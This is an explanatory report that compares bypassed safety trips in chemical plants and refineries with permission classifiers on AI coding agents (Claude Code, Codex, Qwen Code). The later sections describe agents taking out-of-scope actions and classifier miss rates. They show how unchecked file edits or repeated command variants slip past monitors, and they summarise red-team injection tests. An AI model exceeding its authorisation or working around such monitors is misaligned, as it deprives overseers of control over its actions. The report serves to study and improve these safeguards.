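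Other explanations are possible. The control system produced about 250 alarms every ten minutes during the restart, sometimes including more than 60 of the highest priority, so the operators could easily have missed the one about the pump. The consultants also suggest that operators take pride in keeping a plant running and know what a shutdown costs. Blaming the meter would have been convenient for a crew that already wanted to restart. Openbaar Ministerie's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht*, the Dutch public prosecutor's statement of facts, says Esso should have fixed the pump fault before restarting the furnace and should not have used unauthorised bypasses.

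### Bayer: a condition the equipment could not meet

At Bayer CropScience's plant in West Virginia, operators bypassed an interlock because their equipment could not meet its condition. The plant made the insecticide methomyl. A vessel called the residue treater broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. The solvent had to be hot before any methomyl entered, so that each small amount would break down immediately. In cooler solvent, methomyl could build up and then react all at once. The interlock therefore kept the feed valve closed until the vessel's contents reached a minimum temperature.

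The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the problem to a change in that temperature. The original design specified at least 85°C, but the methomyl did not break down well enough, and later studies found that 135°C was ideal. Engineers added a heater to reach 135°C, but more than one operator said it could reach only about 130°C.

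When the solvent was within five or ten degrees of the required temperature, some operators bypassed the interlock and opened the feed valve by hand. The reaction then produced enough heat to raise the temperature the rest of the way. This worked at earlier start-ups, and operators got used to it.

On August 28, 2008, operators bypassed the interlock again, but conditions were different. They hadn't filled the vessel with hot solvent first. Problems elsewhere in the unit had raised the methomyl content of the feed to as much as 40%, but the vessel's cooling system could handle an average of only about 0.5% in the vessel. A second interlock should have kept the feed valve closed until liquid was circulating, but programmers had left it in bypass. By early evening, the vessel held about 1,300 gallons at 60 to 65°C, some 70 degrees below the required temperature. The operator saw the temperature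 rising and thought the heater was working, though its steam valve was closed. The heat was coming from the methomyl and another leftover chemical, which were already reacting. The vessel exploded at about 22:35 and killed two workers.

The operators bypassed the interlock to get around a gap of five or ten degrees, but the bypass removed the limit altogether, so the interlock also gave no protection when the gap was 70 degrees. The board called the two bypassed interlocks the most important layer of protection against a dangerous concentration of methomyl.

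John Bresland, chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, told a congressional committee that bypassing was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2009). The interlock's software required a password for a bypass, but this offered little protection once bypassing had become the normal way to start the unit. More reliable sensors would not have helped either, because the sensors were reading correctly. The plant needed a bigger heater, or a careful study of whether a lower limit was safe.

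### Cape Town: keeping the unit running

Operators may also override a trip that they know is correct because they want to avoid a shutdown. *Incident Learning*, a presentation published by the South African fuel industry's association (SAPIA), describes such a case at Chevron's Cape Town refinery in May 2018. An electrical fault stopped several pumps, and a trip then stopped a feed pump because its inlet pressure was too low. The written procedure for a loss of feed would have led staff to shut off the fuel to a downstream furnace. Instead, they repeatedly tried to restore the feed and asked a control systems analyst to override the trip.

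The analyst asked for the required paperwork, but then overrode the trip "to save the plant" on a promise that the paperwork would follow. Meanwhile, the furnace's fuel valve closed, its main flames went out, and the valve later reopened and let in unburned gas. The gas ignited and damaged the furnace, but nobody was hurt. The override helped the staff put off a shutdown that would probably have prevented the explosion, though it did not itself ignite the gas.

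During the incident, an operator told the shift leader that staff had overridden the same trip the previous December to save the unit. Investigators later found that this had not happened. Staff had asked for the override, but the pressure never fell far enough to set off the trip. The plant had been lucky, but the operator treated the episode as a precedent for overriding the trip.

The investigators found that some staff saw trips as obstacles to keeping units running or restarting them quickly. Some operators also feared reprisals if they shut down a plant. That fear would give them a reason to bypass a trip even if it had never caused a false shutdown.

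In another fatal accident, an explosion killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois in 2004 after an interlock was bypassed. The interlock had correctly blocked a reactor's bottom valve from opening while the reactor was hot and under pressure. With the interlock bypassed, the valve opened and released a cloud of flammable vinyl chloride into the building.

### Kuraray: a bypass that nobody removed

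In May 2018, operators at Kuraray's plastics plant in Texas were starting up a reactor after maintenance. They had flushed it with methanol, but the liquid wouldn't drain to the next piece of equipment because someone had left a manual valve closed. While looking for the cause, the operators disabled an interlock on the reactor. They found the closed valve, but nobody restored the interlock, and the start-up continued.

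The interlock should have responded to high pressure by sending as much chilled liquid as possible through a heat exchanger to cool the ethylene. On the morning of May 19, the pressure passed the interlock's limit, but the interlock didn't respond. An operator had started the same cooling by hand earlier that morning and lowered the pressure, so the interlock might well have helped. At 10:28 a.m., the reactor's relief valve opened. In less than three minutes, it released more than a ton of ethylene towards contractors working nearby. The gas caught fire, probably from their welding, and 23 people were injured.

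The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered the main cause to be the relief system's outlet pipe, not the missing interlock. The pipe pointed horizontally into an area where people worked. If it had released the gas at a safe height, the same rise in pressure should not have hurt anyone.

Disabling a trip briefly to find a fault can be reasonable. Kuraray's mistake was continuing the start-up without checking that the interlock was back on. The Center for Chemical Process Safety mentions forgetfulness and shift changes as common reasons a temporary bypass stays in place. The control room also had many distractions, including the 552 alarms that two operators received in the three and a half hours before the fire.

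### How common is bypassing?

These accidents cannot show how often each motive leads to a bypass. Investigators usually examine a bypass after a real demand, so their reports will tend to include cases where the trip was needed. A plant may disable a sensor that keeps causing false trips, face no demand while it is off, and never appear in an accident report. False trips could therefore cause more bypasses than these few accidents suggest.

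Published figures on bypassing in process plants are scarce, and the best-known figure comes from factory machinery. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study based partly on a survey and published in 2006 by the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time.

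That figure shows that bypassing can be very common when a protective device interferes with everyday work, but it can't be applied directly to refineries. A guard on a lathe may get in a worker's way many times a day, such as during setup or when clearing a jam, while a furnace trip may not act for years. The figure also doesn't support the claim about false trips, because a guard that stops the machine when someone opens it is working as designed.

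An audit at one moment can also miss most bypasses. A function bypassed for 88 hours a year has a 99% chance of being switched on when an auditor arrives, even though its effective PFDavg is about 15 times the calculated value. To estimate lost protection, auditors need the start and end time of every bypass. Unofficial bypasses, like those at Esso's local panel, may not leave a record of these times.

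### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

When people stop responding to alarms after repeated false ones, psychologists call it the "cry wolf" effect. Laboratory experiments have often found it. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. The other 10% responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

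Matching the response rate to the share of real alarms is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real. If 25% are real and a person responds to a random 25%, they will make the right choice for 62.5% of alarms (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch all the real hazards detected. Only 9% of the alarms from the detector in the previous section were real, so a person who matched that rate would ignore 91% of the real hazards it detected.

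False alarms can also make people trust a system less when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), students steered a simulated aircraft while an automatic aid warned them of system failures. Compliance means acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance means assuming all is well when it doesn't. An aid that missed failures mainly reduced reliance, while one that gave false alarms reduced both and harmed the students' overall performance more.

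Professionals at work do not always behave like students in a laboratory. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed almost 500 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close together. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored more real alerts or reacted more slowly. They had often told the aircraft to change course before the alert sounded.

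The controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and judge the danger independently, which many plant operators can't do. At Esso, the operators had a flow reading they didn't trust and hundreds of other alarms to deal with. False alarms probably do more damage when people have no quick way to check them.

Studies of tornado warnings disagree as well. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. A one standard deviation increase in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents' impressions of how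 often warnings were false did not match the actual figures either. Neither study observed behaviour directly, since the first measured deaths and the second relied on what people said they did.

All these studies are about warnings that people can ignore. A trip acts by itself, so an operator who distrusts it has to disable it, either beforehand or to restart the plant after a trip. That takes more effort and may require permission, which should make it rarer than ignoring an alarm. But one decision to bypass a trip can remove protection for years, while someone who ignores one alarm may still respond to the next.

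### Which bypasses would fewer false trips prevent?

False alarms can reduce people's willingness to respond, and they seem to have led the Deepwater Horizon's managers to silence some alarms. False trips may have a similar effect, but none of these accidents clearly shows people bypassing a trip because it had repeatedly activated without cause.

Even a small increase in bypassing caused by false trips could matter when engineers choose between voting arrangements. In the worked example, 1oo2 misses slightly fewer demands than 2oo3 but trips falsely far more often. If those false trips led staff to bypass 1oo2 for just two more hours a year than 2oo3, its effective PFDavg would rise from 0.00053 to about 0.00076, slightly above the 0.00072 for 2oo3. This is another reason to prefer 2oo3, although nobody seems to have measured how many hours of bypass a false trip causes.

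Reducing false trips would not have solved the problems at Bayer or Cape Town. At Bayer, even an accurate temperature sensor would have blocked the feed at every start-up, because the solvent really was too cool. In such cases, a company has to change the equipment, the start-up procedure or the pressure on operators to keep producing, and strictly control any bypass that remains. Similarly, people may switch off an AI agent's permission prompts either because the prompts are mistaken or because they correctly interrupt work that people want to finish.

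## How do plants permit bypasses and restarts without losing protection?

Plants sometimes need to bypass trips. If a technician tests a pressure sensor by simulating a dangerous pressure, a live trip will shut down the plant, and disconnecting a faulty sensor for repair can do the same. At start-up, a pump has no flow until it runs, so a low-flow trip would keep it from starting. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists testing, repair and start-up as ordinary reasons for a bypass.

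Plants therefore need written criteria for when a bypass is acceptable. American offshore rules allow one only for start-up, maintenance or testing. But when the offshore regulator, BSEE (2025), inspected five production platforms run by five companies, it found that the companies disagreed about what "maintenance" covers, and several allowed bypasses for "troubleshooting". A Chevron rule prohibits any bypass meant to keep production going during an upset. Such a rule would have forbidden the override at Chevron's Cape Town refinery.

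CCPS first recommends designing the plant to need fewer bypasses. Engineers can choose safeguards that stay on during start-up, schedule tests for planned outages, or install spare sensors so that technicians can repair one while the others still protect the plant. Where start-up requires a bypass, AIChE recommends automating it. The control system disables the trip only once certain conditions are met, and a timer restores it after a set period.

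### How long can a trip stay off?

Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the main clauses of IEC 61511 on bypasses. One requires operators to know the longest time a trip may stay in bypass, but it doesn't specify how to choose that time.

Process Improvement Institute (2025) proposes a limit for exceptional cases: a single bypass may raise a function's PFDavg to at most 3.16 times its normal value. That number is the square root of ten, or half a step on the tenfold scales common in risk assessment. With the earlier formula for effective PFDavg, averaged over one year and with nothing replacing the trip, the limit works out as follows:

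| Normal PFDavg | Highest PFDavg allowed | Longest bypass in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 88 days |
| 0.01 | 0.0316 | 8 days |
| 0.001 | 0.00316 | 19 hours |

The more reliable the trip, the shorter the bypass it can tolerate. The institute would allow such a bypass only for a strong need and only once in several test intervals. The restriction matters because the limit does not account for how much reliability the hazard requires. The bypass could raise a function's average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) from 0.005 to 0.016, reducing the function from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 to SIL 1.

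A stricter approach allows only as much bypass time as fits within the margin between the calculated average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) and the required one. The petrol tank's trip needs a PFDavg of at most 0.00456. A single channel tested every six months has a PFDavg of 0.0044, which leaves room for about an hour and a half of bypass a year. The two proof tests alone could take that long. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement has a PFDavg of 0.00072, which leaves room for about 34 hours.

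### What protects the plant in the meantime?

Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. A common substitute is an operator who watches another gauge and stops the process by hand. If the substitute fails in a fraction s of demands, then

effective PFDavg = (1 − b) × PFDavg + b × s

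where b is again the fraction of time in bypass. In the earlier example of a SIL 3 function in bypass 1% of the time, an operator who fails one time in ten would lower the effective PFDavg from 0.011 to 0.0017, which brings the protection back from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

The operator counts as a substitute only if the gauge doesn't depend on the bypassed sensor and the risk assessment hasn't already counted the same response as protection. The petrol tank's assessment had already counted the operator's response to the high-level alarm. AIChE adds that plants should check that the substitute equipment works before the bypass begins, and should avoid combining a bypass with other non-routine process changes.

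Several bypasses at once can leave a plant unprotected, even if each might seem tolerable while the other safeguards work. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) describes an alumina plant where, in 1999, the pressure controller was in manual mode, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed and staff had disabled the relief valves. After an electrical failure, a vessel burst and 29 people were injured.

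Where staff apply a bypass also matters, because one bypass can disable more than one trip. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for offshore inspectors, calls for special care with overrides on a valve or other output, since several trips may rely on the same valve. BSEE found a similar problem with pressure sensors that serve both a high-pressure and a low-pressure trip. Some start-ups require only the low-pressure trip to be off, but operators often chose a "maintenance bypass" that disabled both.

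### Who approves a bypass, and who knows about it?

The CCPS guidelines that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduces call for technical and management approval at a suitable level. HSE expects a higher level of approval for safety-critical equipment and for longer overrides. It makes sense to involve someone outside the shift because the people running the plant are under the most pressure to avoid a shutdown. One offshore company nevertheless allowed bypasses of up to 12 hours after only a conversation between the control room operator and the platform's manager.

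An outside approver can be under pressure too. AIChE warns that people who have to issue permits quickly may slip into a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. A plant can avoid some rushed approvals by analysing predictable bypasses in advance, such as those for start-up, and writing a procedure for each.

IEC 61511 requires key locks, passwords or similar protection against unauthorised bypasses. Another clause, which the training site Instrumentation Tools quotes, requires authorisation, an indication and a log entry for every bypass. But the standard mentions time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses only in a note, as something designers can consider, so a plant can comply without a timer.

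The next shift also has to know which trips are off. HSE expects operators to hand over this information in writing and in conversation, face to face where practicable, with other team members cross-checking it. CCPS recommends a display that lists every disabled safety system, so the new shift doesn't depend entirely on what the previous one remembered to mention.

### Which controls hold up?

Equipment enforces some of these controls, while others work only if people follow the rules. Both kinds have failed:

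| Control | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Timer that restores the trip | Equipment | Esso's operators used older switches without a timer |
| Key or password | Equipment, if people guard the key | Bayer's password did not prevent routine bypassing |
| List of active bypasses | Equipment | Changes to the trip program may not appear on it |
| Outside approval | People | A Cape Town analyst overrode a trip before the paperwork existed |
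| Operator as substitute | People | Operators typically fail about one time in ten |
| Log, handover and audit | People | Offshore staff left bypasses out of the log |

Most evidence on how often such controls fail comes from inspections. BSEE's *Improperly Bypassed Safety Device Poses Work and Environmental Hazards* (2020) reports more than 40 violations for improper bypassing in three years, and shows a high-level device disabled with a zip tie. In the 2025 inspections, staff at multiple companies did not properly follow company rules for tracking bypasses. Several platforms' data recorders weren't working, and companies did not produce audits that their own procedures required. Neither document gives the number of bypasses that staff handled correctly, so there is no failure rate to compare with that of timers or locks.

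Some companies also told BSEE that they had kept devices in bypass for long periods because waves and weather were causing nuisance trips and alarms. This is more direct evidence than the accidents in the previous section that false trips lead to bypassing.

In the most serious case, a construction team altered the program of a facility's safety system to bypass groups of devices while the facility was offline. Nobody reversed the changes, and the facility went back into production with its entire safety system in bypass.

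A timer is probably the most dependable of these controls, because it works even if everyone forgets the bypass. But it helps only if the plant has no other way to disable the trip, so someone has to find and remove any alternatives. A written procedure has the same weakness. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Kuraray had a bypass procedure but did not use it for the interlock that its operators disabled.

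Some automatic controls on bypasses can keep protection off when it is needed. Elliott, who works for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, recommends software that won't let an operator end a bypass while the measurement is beyond the trip limit, to prevent accidental shutdowns. This is useful when the sensor is on a workbench and giving a meaningless reading. At Esso, the software would have kept the low-flow trip off for as long as the flow was too low. A plant with such software needs another way to stop the process quickly.

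### From the trip to the restart

A trip normally latches, meaning it stays in effect after the measurement returns to normal. Suppose low flow has shut off the fuel to a furnace and the flow then recovers. If the fuel valve reopened by itself, gas could enter a hot firebox with no flame and explode, as at Cape Town. Without a latch, a plant with an intermittent fault might also stop and restart repeatedly, with the hazards of a restart each time.

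For the furnace, the way back has four steps:

1. The fuel valve stays closed, whatever the flow meter now shows.
2. Staff find out why the flow was low. One trip often sets off others, so they need a record of which came first.
3. The start conditions have to be met. There must be enough flow through the tubes and air through the firebox to clear out any gas, and the start-up team should confirm that no bypass remains from the repair.
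4. A person resets the trip. This should only permit a restart, and the operator then lights the burners in the normal sequence.

The latch and many of the start conditions act by engineering. Finding the cause depends on people, because a reset button works just as well for someone who has skipped that step, as Esso's crew did. The logic solver can check that the flow is normal, but not whether anyone knows why it was low. A company can require a second person to approve the explanation before the reset, though that is again a rule people have to follow. (The same problem arises in deciding who may restore an AI agent's autonomy.)

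Designers should settle these steps before they build the system. Kenexis points out that clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511 includes several items on startup and restart that are often overlooked. The same clause also requires a maximum false trip rate.

### Was the trip real or false?

After a trip, the plant should record whether there was a real demand. A clause quoted in Grone (2019), *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, requires plants to keep monitoring how often each function faces a demand, what caused it and what action followed, as well as the cause and frequency of false trips. If these differ from what the designers expected, the plant must analyse the difference and, if necessary, change the system.

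Grone, who also works for Schneider Electric, gives the example of a heater at a small refinery. The designers expected low fuel-gas pressure to cause a demand about once in 30 years, and they specified a SIL 1 trip. The refinery later began replacing the fuel filter yearly instead of quarterly to save money. The gas was dirty, the filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Technicians tested the trip regularly, but nobody noticed that the demand rate had risen about thirtyfold until an auditor looked at the maintenance records.

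If the trip had a PFDavg of 0.05, such a change would raise the expected frequency of an accident from once in 600 years to once in 20. Grone's recalculation raised the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 3. A thirtyfold increase would do this only if the original requirement was already in the stricter part of SIL 1. Changing the filter more often would probably be cheaper than building a SIL 3 function. AIChE similarly suggests that more than about one real demand a year may indicate a problem with the process design.

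Two trips would have been a good reason for the refinery to ask about the filter, without waiting for five. If demands arrive at random and the true rate is once in 30 years, the chance of at least two in five years is about 1 in 80, and the chance of at least five is about one in a million. Two trips would not prove the design was wrong, since in a plant with 200 such functions you would expect two or three to trip at least twice in five years by chance.

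Engineers can run the same kind of check on false trips. In the worked example, a plant with 200 functions in 2oo3 expects about 0.4 false trips a year, so the chance of three or more in a year is about 1%. If that happens, engineers should suspect that common causes are more frequent than they assumed, or that faulty sensors are staying unrepaired. A very low count can also be a sign of trips in bypass, since a bypassed trip can't cause a false shutdown.

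The comparison is only as accurate as the log. If operators record a clogged filter as a "nuisance trip", the count misses a real demand. The log also needs a category for unexplained trips, since calling them all false assumes that there was no danger.

### An unexplained trip in Saudi Arabia

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. After an unexplained trip, the plant restarted while the intruders were still in its network. *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a 2022 US Department of Justice press release about two indictments, is the main official account. Prosecutors allege that the attackers installed malware meant to stop the controllers from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the plant down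 twice.

The press release gives no dates for the shutdowns. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that an early version of the malware led to a shutdown within minutes, and that an updated version led to another several weeks later. E&E News dates the first to a Saturday in June and the second to 4 August, but Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) dates the second to 7 August.

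After the June shutdown, Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, examined the suspect one in its laboratory and found nothing wrong. The plant restarted, and the intruders had about two more months before the August shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate that shutdown, told a conference that Schneider had mistaken the attack for a mechanical failure and should have looked at what had happened in the plant. Schneider replied that it had not been on site in June, and that disconnecting the controller from power had cleared its memory. E&E News, however, reports that the company's specialists did run tests on site.

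Whoever is right, the laboratory result did not explain the trip. If the process was normal and the controller was sound, something else must have caused it. The trip was false by the usual definition, because no process measurement had crossed a danger limit, but it was also the clearest sign that the protection itself was under attack. The average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) does not account for such attacks, and an intruder can disable several redundant channels at once.

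A lapse in key control also helped the intruders. They could overwrite a controller only if its key switch was in the "program" position, and some of the plant's controllers had been left that way.

Keeping a refinery idle until engineers had explained every trip would be expensive, and most unexplained trips probably have harmless causes. But some checks cost little compared with a shutdown. Before a restart, staff can compare the controller's program with the approved copy, check the position of its key and ask whether anyone has had remote access. They should also save the controller's memory before disconnecting it. Doing so in June might have exposed the attack two months earlier.

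## What automatic checks already withdraw autonomy from AI agents?

Some AI coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, automatically go back to asking for human approval when a monitor blocks too many of their actions. The best documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

In approval mode, Claude Code asks before most commands and file changes. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, acknowledges that a developer therefore can't start a large task and walk away. Developers could already avoid the permission prompts by using a bypass mode. In March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, handles the approvals. It was intended for people who would otherwise have switched the checks off. Since August 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have started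 in auto mode.

### How auto mode checks an action

An action can take one of three routes, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do most actions that the user's own rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because they are routine and the developer can usually review and undo them.
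3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (text commands to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model rechecks the same information, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Auto mode therefore blocks an action only when both stages flag it, which is a 2oo2 voting arrangement.

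The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. However, it also means the classifier lacks some facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks job abc123, the classifier may not be able to tell whose job that is.

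This separation is weaker than the one between a plant's control system and its SIS. In March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as the agent, so the classifier and the agent could have the same blind spots.

The classifier has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and changing live services. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The user can't lift other blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to outsiders.

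### From a blocked action to reversion

After a single block, the agent keeps working independently. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code asks a person to approve the next action. If the person approves, auto mode resumes, so one click can restore the agent's autonomy without anyone having to find out why the blocks occurred.

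Users can't change these limits. The count toward the limit of twenty lasts for the whole session and resets only after reaching that limit has returned the agent to approval mode. Only blocked actions count, so a harmful action that the classifier misses brings the agent no closer to approval mode. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action, much as a fuel valve closes when it loses its signal.

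Unattended runs have no person to ask. In March, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the November 2026 documentation, a blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. The classifier still checks each action, but repeated blocks no longer stop the run, so an agent can keep trying variants of a forbidden command. Since a recent version, unattended runs start in approval mode unless the operator chooses otherwise. In that mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone approved it in advance.

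Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar rule, but it first confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A second agent reviews only the actions that would cross that boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in a version from May 2026, explains that Codex stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Both counts apply within one turn, which is the work the agent does in response to one message. Denials older than the last 50 reviews stop counting, whereas Claude Code's total keeps them.

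A person can then approve a single retry of one denied action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again. Similarly, the reset on a furnace permits a restart but doesn't override the start conditions.

Qwen Code, the coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a milder rule. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, also from May 2026, the agent sends only its next action to a person after three blocks in a row, and the session stays in auto mode. Two classifier failures in a row have the same effect.

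| Agent | Limit | What happens | How independent work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Auto mode pauses and a person decides | The person approves the action |
| Codex | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The current turn ends | The person starts a new turn |
| Qwen Code | 3 blocks or 2 classifier failures in a row | A person decides on the next action | At once, for all later actions |

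### The error rates that vendors publish

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first contained ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
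|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft | 1,000 | Missed actions | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage has the effect expected of 2oo2 voting. It makes false blocks about 21 times rarer but misses two and a half to three times as common.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use and also the least certain. It reflects about nine misses among 52 actions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to catch.

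In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

A 17% miss rate matters more if the agent can keep trying. If each variant of a forbidden command had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the agent would get at least one through 43% of the time with three attempts and 84% of the time with ten. Real attempts probably succeed less often than this, because a classifier that blocks one variant is likely to block similar ones. Still, stopping unattended runs probably gave some protection that the current rule doesn't.

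Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work during a two-week pilot. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

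Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, so part of the gain could have come from tuning against them. Better evidence comes from a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this set, the new one missed about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the improved version, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from blocking more.

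In another test in the same post, Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each, using hostile instructions hidden in content the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against recent Claude models in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them, and the test shows less about the classifier than it seems to. With an OpenAI model in Codex, automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, said he would love to believe the Claude results but wanted more independent confirmation.

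OpenAI's figures for Codex look similar to Anthropic's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of boundary-crossing requests in a sample of internal work and denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, the sandbox contained 9,280 and the reviewer checked the other 720. It denied seven, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials. Only three interruptions reached a person, compared with the 720 that approval mode would have caused.

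In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the blocks could equally be false ones. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

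### Why an independent test found 81% missed

The first independent test of auto mode produced far worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. The goal of each request was clear, but its exact scope often wasn't. For each one, the researchers had a fixed list of the items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

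| | Out of scope | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 115 | 89 |
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Error rate | 81.0% missed | 19.8% false blocks |

Auto mode blocked 19% of the out-of-scope actions and 20% of the authorised ones, so it did not distinguish between them on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, a small difference.

Part of the explanation is that many actions never reached the classifier. If the agent uses the cancel command to cancel someone else's job, the classifier checks the command. But in some tasks the command wasn't available, so the agent edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Edits inside the project folder run without a check. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits of this kind, and 51 of those were out of scope. The agent used the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade the classifier. A plant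 would have the same problem if liquid could reach a vessel through a pipe with no sensor.

Unchecked edits explain only part of the gap. The classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did check, and it blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

The rest comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Anthropic measured false blocks on ordinary work, most of which is plainly harmless. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, so that two nearly identical commands could have opposite labels. This is like testing a flow trip only with readings close to the trip point. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different workloads and don't contradict each other. Their labels contain some error, since a language model assigned them and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases.

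The classifier was stricter when a request concerned a live or shared system. In those cases it missed 75% of out-of-scope actions instead of 88%, but false blocks rose from 9% to 35%. In effect, it moved its trip point but got no better at telling out-of-scope actions from in-scope ones.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a more basic cause. It repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer models and three products, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request never mentioned whose files they were, so any monitor would have had to guess that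 rule.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and submitted the same actions again:

| Agent | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

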